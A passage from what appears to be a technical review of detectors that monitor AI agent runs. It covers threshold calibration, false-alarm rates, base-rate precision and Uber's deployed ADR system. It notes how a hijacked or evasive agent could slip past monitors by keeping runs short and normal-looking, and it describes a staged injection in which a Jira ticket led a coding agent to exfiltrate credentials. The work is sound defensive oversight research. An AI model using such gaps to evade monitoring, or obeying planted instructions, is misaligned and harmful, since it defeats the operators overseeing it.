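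Testing many thresholds normally increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure must accept the first bad threshold on the list before it can reach any other bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and 100 runs, it would allow only two false alarms instead of four, which would force a higher threshold that misses more failures.

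### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with at least 95% confidence, the chosen threshold raises an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs. The 95% reflects chance in which runs end up in the calibration set. The 10% counts whole runs, so it already includes the build-up of false alarms over steps. The guarantee doesn't ensure that CURA will catch any failures or that most of its alarms will be right.

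Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 200 random splits of the successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets. The false-alarm rate on the test set exceeded budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, respectively. These figures are close to the permitted 5% of splits, and some of the excess would come from chance variation in small test sets.

They also compared CURA with two simpler alarms, one that uses a cumulative sum of output tokens and one that fires after a fixed number of steps.

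| False-alarm budget | CURA: recall | CURA: false-alarm rate | Tokens: recall | Tokens: false-alarm rate | Steps: recall | Steps: false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 0.27 | 2.8% | 0.18 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 5.6% | 0.34 | 6.9% | 0.34 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 14.0% | 0.38 | 15.9% | 0.47 | 14.5% |

At the 10% budget, CURA's recall is 0.41, compared with 0.34 for both simple alarms, one of which just fires at step 40. The difference is about five failures out of 71. CURA was scored on held-out runs, while the simple alarms were scored on the same runs used to set their thresholds, so the comparison may understate CURA's lead. At the 5% budget, the token alarm did slightly better.

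When Kumar and colleagues replayed the runs used to set CURA's threshold, CURA caught 42.3% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. The median warning came 31 steps before the end of the run. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in the browser and none of the five in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed were usually short, looked normal and ended with the agent confidently claiming success.

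### When the guarantee lapses

Learn-then-Test assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, Claude Opus 5, but kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. The scores also became less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.828 to 0.717. As with other baselines, changing the model means recalibrating.

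The guarantee can fail even if the agent stays the same, because the budget applies to the average over the benchmark's mix of tasks. At the 10% budget, CURA wrongly flagged 7 of 65 successful runs (10.8%) on tasks with several applications, but none of 20 in the image editor. A company that used the agent only for work across several applications might get more false alarms than the budget allows from the first day, though the counts are too small to be sure.

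Attacks don't affect the false-alarm guarantee, because calibration uses only successful runs, but they could easily lower recall. A hijacked agent that quickly sends one email wouldn't repeat itself or write that its approach isn't working. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to avoid detection could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases, and they don't claim that CURA would catch it.

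### Matching the response to the false-positive rate

The false-positive rate an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Logging an alarm doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it uses few resources, so a rate of 10% or 20% may be fine if analysts consult the log only when they are already investigating something.

Reviewing alarms takes time. If an operator has 1,000 normal sessions a day and each check takes ten minutes, a 5% false-alarm rate means more than eight hours of review a day, while a 1% rate means less than two. Too many false alarms can also end the monitoring. According to *ConfGuard*, they are why operators switch off the monitoring of industrial machines.

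A pause makes the user wait until somebody approves the next step. The operator can pause the agent less often by checking only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. If 2 of an agent's 50 steps are payments, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate per step interrupts about 2% of normal sessions instead of 39%. For agents that look up information, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) suggests a less disruptive automatic response, which is to make the agent retrieve the information again.

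A false alarm does the most harm when it stops the agent, because this destroys good work and may leave a task half done. Kumar and colleagues calculated what would happen if CURA ended every run that raised an alarm. The alarm thresholds were tuned on the same runs and carry no guarantee.

| False-alarm rate | Output tokens saved | Tasks fully solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stopping | 0% | 80.3% |
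| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% |

The same alarm can be more useful if it triggers a milder response than stopping the run. At the threshold for a 20% budget, CURA wrongly flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. Stopping those runs would have left 244 of the 361 tasks solved, or 68%. Kumar and colleagues instead reran the tasks with Claude Opus 5 as a supervisor, which responded to alarms by sending a short correction or ordering a new plan. The agent still solved 38 of the 46 tasks and also solved 23 that it had previously failed, for a total of 305, or 84%. Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt, since they say chance differences between runs could explain 13 of the 23 recoveries.

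An operator can attach several responses to one score, with a low threshold for logging, a higher one for review and the highest for stopping the run. On the replayed runs, CURA's threshold for a 20% budget was about 5.5 and caught 61% of failures; for 10% it was about 17 and caught 42%; and for 5% it was about 43 and caught 28%. Within a single run, a higher threshold never gives an earlier warning than a lower one. The highest threshold had the longest median warning, 42 steps compared with 19 for the lowest, only because the failures that reached it were long.

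Strict thresholds also take the longest to calibrate. An agent that runs ten times a week takes about three weeks to produce the 29 normal sessions needed for a 10% budget, but 30 weeks to produce the 299 needed for a 1% budget. Until then, and again after every model change, an automatic stop at the 1% level has no statistical guarantee, so the operator would do better to use the alarms for logging or review.

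## False-positive rates on benchmarks and in deployment

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how often attacks occur as well as on the detector. Suppose a share a of all sessions contains an attack, and a detector has recall R and false-positive rate F. In N sessions it raises N × a × R true alarms and N × (1 − a) × F false ones, so

precision = aR ÷ [aR + (1 − a)F].

The table applies this to an invented detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

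| Attack rate | True alarms per 10,000 sessions | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | 7,740 | 70 | 99% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 16% | 1,440 | 420 | 77% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. Almost every alarm is real when half the sessions contain attacks, but if only one session in 1,000 contains an attack, an analyst has to check more than 50 alarms to find it.

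This argument comes from intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computers and networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance, and that useful precision may require an unattainably low rate. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore the base rate, which is how often intrusions happen. An earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), presented the conclusion as contrary to previous thinking.

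The formula also gives the false-positive rate F an operator needs for half of all alarms to be real, which is F = aR/(1 − a). With one attack per 1,000 sessions and a recall of 90%, F has to be 0.09%, or nine false alarms per 10,000 normal sessions. Few test sets are large enough to check this. By the calibration formula in the previous section, an operator needs about 3,000 independent normal sessions with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. With 300 such sessions, the operator can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

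Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of an operator's sessions. In conventional security, false alerts can far outnumber true ones. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a study of one large security centre that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. This is the precision of the centre's alerts, so it doesn't give an attack rate for agents. The examples below assume 10 attacks in 10,000 sessions.

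### Rates derived from published precision and recall

Some studies report a false-positive rate directly. SafetyDrift flagged 11.8% of safe traces, for example, and CURA flagged 5.6% of successful runs at its 10% budget. Others give only precision and recall, but if the numbers of normal and anomalous traces are equal, the rate follows from

F = R × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

Liu and colleagues' results for TraceAegis suggest a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, a recall of 0.963 means that TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal traces, and a precision of 0.967 implies 10 false alarms. These counts give an accuracy of (289 + 290) ÷ 600 = 0.965, which matches the reported figure. The false-positive rate is therefore 10 in 300, or 3.3%.

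The same derivation gives all the rates in the next table.

| Model | Clinic: TraceAegis | Clinic: model alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis | Purchasing: model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36% | 52% | 22% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 16% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.7% | 12% | 12% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

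Two entries are less certain than the rest. TraceAegis with Qwen3 has a reported accuracy of 0.943 on the clinic agent, but the derived counts give 0.940. Gemma alone has a reported accuracy of 0.679 on purchasing, but with its reported recall, the highest possible accuracy on a balanced test set is 0.673. One of the published numbers may be a misprint.

TraceAegis's false-positive rate ranges from 1% to 36%, depending on the language model and the agent. Gemini has the lowest rate on purchasing traces but the second highest on clinic traces.

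Suppose the clinic handles 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of them attacked, and runs TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3. It would get about 10 true alarms and 333 false ones (3.33% of 9,990), for a precision of 2.8%. Checking them all would take 57 hours a day at the ten minutes per alarm assumed earlier. The estimate is rough because the 3.33% comes from 10 false alarms in 300 traces, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 6%, or 200 to 600 false alarms a day.

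The ranking of two detectors can also reverse when attacks are rare. On the clinic benchmark, TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B has a higher F1 than the same model alone, 0.948 compared with 0.865. In the 10,000 sessions above, however, TraceAegis would catch 9.7 attacks with 766 false alarms, and the model alone would catch 7.8 with 200. Catching about two more attacks might be worth 566 more false alarms for agents that handle payments, but an operator can't determine that from F1 on a balanced test set.

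False alarms would be much more frequent for agents whose work is less predictable. In the AgentSentry study, TraceAegis flagged about 35% of normal AgentDojo runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that rate would produce about 3,500 false alarms daily.

When Liu and colleagues removed the content rules from TraceAegis, the derived false-positive rate rose from 7.7% to 14% with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 3.3% to 10% with DeepSeek-V3. TraceAegis flags a session if either the structural check or the content check fails, so dropping the content check alone could not have added alarms. The version without rules must therefore have used some other judgement in their place, most likely the language model's own.

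### Trajectory Guard and TrajAD

Trajectory Guard's derived false-positive rate is about 5%, or about 49 false alarms on the 1,000 good traces in Advani's test. The rate seems to depend on the format of the traces. It is about 9.5% for plans written as plain-language steps and 3.8% for structured tool calls.

The language models that Advani used for comparison have very different derived rates, even when their F1 scores are close.

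| Detector | F1 | Recall | Derived false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 91% | 5% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 97% | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 82% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.85 | 94% | 23% |

GPT-4o mini has the same F1 as Trajectory Guard because its higher recall offsets its higher false-positive rate. If 10 of 10,000 daily sessions were attacks, GPT-4o mini would catch less than one more attack a day than Trajectory Guard, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of about 500.

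The false-positive rate of TrajAD, the language model trained to find an agent's first faulty step, can't be determined from its reported results. Liu and colleagues, a different group from TraceAegis's, report a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5% on a balanced test set, but don't make clear how they averaged these figures. If both figures describe anomalous traces only, the false-positive rate is about 17%. If they are averages over normal and anomalous traces, it could be about 12% or about 23%. Neither interpretation gives exactly the reported macro-F1 of 81.8%.

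### What happens at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent-trace detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed them with normal traces. The share was between 16.5% and 59% in Skynet's tests, about half in TraceAegis's and as high as 86.3% in one of Zavrak's. None of the eleven evaluations varied the share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues didn't do a systematic review, so they may have missed some detectors.

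Precision figures from such different test sets can't be compared directly. The same detector could have 99% precision on a test set with 86% attacks and 77% on one with 16%, as the first table showed.

Abbasi and colleagues used their own detectors' recall and false-positive rates on AgentDrift to calculate the precision they would have if attacks were rare, at a rate of 2%. The table also includes Meta's AlignmentCheck, with its standard decision rule.

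| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour classifier | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
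| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The combined classifier has an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision works out at about 80% on the test set, where half the sessions contain attacks. If only 2% of sessions contained attacks, precision would fall to 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it would be 0.4%.

The recurrent network does better mainly because it flags far fewer normal sessions, though it misses almost a third of the attacks. The word-frequency classifier flagged none of the 825 normal sessions, but it benefited from AgentDrift's templates, as described earlier.

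These calculations assume that normal sessions and attacks would score as they did in the test, and that only their proportions would change. An operator's normal sessions could easily be harder or easier to classify. The combined classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the deliberately difficult ones, which make up 27% of the normal sessions in the test. At a 2% attack rate, changing only the normal sessions would move precision from 11.7% if all were ordinary to 3.9% if all were difficult.

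Whether an alarm on a failed attack counts as a false positive also depends on what the detector is meant to find. The combined classifier flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attacker planted instructions but the agent didn't follow them. Abbasi and colleagues scored these sessions separately. Such alarms are false positives if the aim is to find hijacked agents, but they are useful for finding poisoned documents.

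AlignmentCheck's results show how much the false-positive rate can change from one benchmark to another, even for an untrained monitor.

| Model running AlignmentCheck | False-positive rate on AgentDrift | False-positive rate on AgentDojo | Precision on AgentDojo at 2% attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

With Llama, about nine in ten alarms would be false on either benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does much better on AgentDojo but worse on AgentDrift. Its AgentDojo precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, because the test included only 392 normal runs and the model flagged about 15 of them. Some of those flags came from refusals to answer, since AlignmentCheck counts any unreadable answer as an alarm. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate falls to 2.8%.

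Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, and a separate false-positive rate for each kind of normal session. Operators could then substitute their own attack rate and mix of work.

### ADR, Uber's deployed detector

Li and colleagues provide figures from both benchmarks and daily use of their system, ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response). It had run at Uber for more than ten months, reached over 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. ADR uses language models to analyse what each agent did and why, rather than learning a baseline from past behaviour, so the results are evidence about false alarms in deployment but not about how well baselines work.

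In the published tests of ADR's two-tier design, GPT-4o did the initial screening and Claude Sonnet 4 investigated the doubtful cases.

A second tier can help because, under the base-rate formula, precision rises when attacks make up a larger share of the sessions checked. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, TraceAegis flags about 343 of 10,000 sessions, including an average of 9.6 of the 10 attacks. Attacks therefore make up 2.8% of the flagged sessions, compared with 0.1% of all sessions. If a second detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% checked only the flagged sessions, it would leave about 9 true alarms and 17 false ones, for a precision of 34%. This assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic because a strange but harmless session may well trigger both.

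#### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a benchmark of 260 benign and 42 malicious tasks. The tasks average 28.5 tool calls and use tools from 133 MCP servers. They tested ADR on this benchmark and on 93 tasks from AgentDojo. They compared ADR with three systems: ALRPHFS, which looks for 301 learned attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model; GuardAgent, which checks actions against 47 security policies; and LlamaFirewall, Meta's security package for agents.

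| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADR | 28 (67%) | 0 | 38 (100%) | 3 (5.5%) |
| ALRPHFS | 17 (40%) | 34 (13%) | 32 (84%) | 3 (5.5%) |
| GuardAgent | 9 (21%) | 30 (12%) | 27 (71%) | 8 (15%) |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 (19%) | 40 (15%) | 37 (97%) | 21 (38%) |

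ADR raised no false alarms on ADR-Bench, but 260 tasks are too few to show that its true rate is near zero. If the true rate were 1.1%, ADR would still have a 5% chance of raising none. At Uber's volume, that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms a day. The AgentDojo result is even less precise, since 3 false alarms in 55 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 15%.

The second tier prevents most of the false alarms. The first tier settled only 40.7% of the ADR-Bench tasks, or about 123 of 302, and sent the rest to the second tier. Even if the rest included all 42 malicious tasks, at least 137 of the 260 benign tasks were also sent on. If every task sent on counted as an alarm, the first tier would have a false-positive rate of at least 53%.

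The main benefit of using tiers is saving time and money. A task that ended at the first tier took 2.3 seconds and cost $0.017, compared with 29.7 seconds and $0.029 for one that continued past it. The average cost was $0.024 per task, so 10,000 sessions of similar size a day would cost about $240.

The first tier also dismissed some real attacks. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the second tier, recall rose from 67% to about 80%. There were two false alarms in 260 cases, too few to show that the true false-positive rate had changed.

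ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of five that abused an agent's permissions. An agent that misuses its legitimate access may look much like one doing its job.

The benchmark scores may somewhat overstate ADR's performance. Uber's team wrote ADR-Bench and uses both benchmarks to check changes to ADR's prompts and models before release. GPT-4 generated some of the benign tasks, which may be tidier than employees' real requests.

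LlamaFirewall's false-positive rate also varied with the test setup. It flagged 38% of benign AgentDojo tasks in tests by Li and colleagues, who describe their version as a prompt classifier with heuristic rules. Abbasi and colleagues tested only the package's AlignmentCheck prompt, on a different set of AgentDojo runs, and found rates of 17% and 4%.

#### Alerts in daily use

ADR's precision was 100% on ADR-Bench but lower in deployment at Uber, where analysts label the sessions it flags as suspicious. They judged 34% of these alerts to be true positives, 49% to be false positives, and 17% to be true but not malicious, mostly the work of Uber's own security testers. Precision in deployment is therefore 34% if only malicious or harmful cases count, or 51% if the non-malicious ones count too.

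The 49% is a share of alerts, not of normal sessions, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Calculating that rate also requires the number of alerts, which Li and colleagues don't report. If analysts received 20 alerts a day from 10,000 sessions, about 10 would be false and the rate would be about 0.1%. With 200 alerts a day, it would be about 1%. Recall can't be calculated from the labels either, because nobody looked for missed attacks in the sessions that ADR didn't flag.

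Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Li and colleagues regard these alerts as cautious referrals that analysts later cleared, and distinguish them from plain errors on a benchmark task. Analysts still have to spend time checking each one.

The mix of incidents also differed from the benchmark's. Leaked credentials, such as passwords and keys, were the most common true positives, and most other kinds of attack were extremely rare. ADR found hundreds of serious credential exposures in 26 categories. Analysts soon had more credential alerts than they could review, and the secret had often left the company's network before the alert appeared.

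Uber therefore added blocking hooks, which run a much simpler check. Before a prompt goes to the model, a program searches it for known credential formats and strings random enough to be keys, and can block the prompt. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, this check flagged 212 unique strings as credentials, 206 of them correctly, for a precision of 97.2%.

The check doesn't use a language model. It can be this precise because credentials have recognisable patterns. Li and colleagues say that such simple methods fail on attacks that can't be detected without understanding context. The figure is based on credentials rather than sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with the precision of ADR's alerts.

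Li and colleagues also tested ADR with staged attacks. In one, a malicious email created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions, which led a coding agent to read local credentials and send them out. ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the access to the credentials and the outgoing data. These tests show that ADR can follow an attack through several steps, but they don't measure its error rates.

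### The main rates compared

The next table lists the main figures. The anomalous share is a share of the test set, and includes rule violations for SafetyDrift and failed tasks for CURA. The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the detectors were tested on different normal sessions and targeted different problems.

| Detector and test | Unit | Anomalous share | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported or derived |
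| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | Session | 50% (inferred) | 96% | 3.3% | Derived |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | Session | 50% (inferred) | 97% | 7.7% | Derived |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone, clinic | Session | 50% (inferred) | 78% | 2.0% | Derived |
| TraceAegis, all models and both agents | Session | 50% (inferred) | 71–97% | 1–36% | Derived |
| TraceAegis, AgentDojo | Session | – | – | 34–36% | Reported |
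| Trajectory Guard, generated anomalies | Trace | 46% | 91% | About 5% | Derived |
| TrajAD, TrajBench | Trace | 50% | 82% (averaging unclear) | Can't be fixed | – |
| SafetyDrift, simulated tasks | Trace | 53% | 95% | 11.8% | Reported |
| CURA at a 10% budget, OSWorld | Run | 20% | 41% | 5.6% | Reported |
| Combined classifier, AgentDrift | Session | 50% | 77% | 19.2% | Reported |
| Recurrent network, AgentDrift | Session | 50% | 68% | 4.5% | Reported |
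| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | Run | 85% | 90% | 17.3% | Reported |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | Run | 85% | 88% | 3.8% | Reported |
| ADR, ADR-Bench | Task | 14% | 67% | 0% (95% upper bound 1.1%) | Reported (bound derived) |
| ADR, AgentDojo | Task | 41% | 100% | 5.5% | Reported |
| ADR, daily use at Uber | Session | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (49% of alerts were false) | Share of alerts reported |
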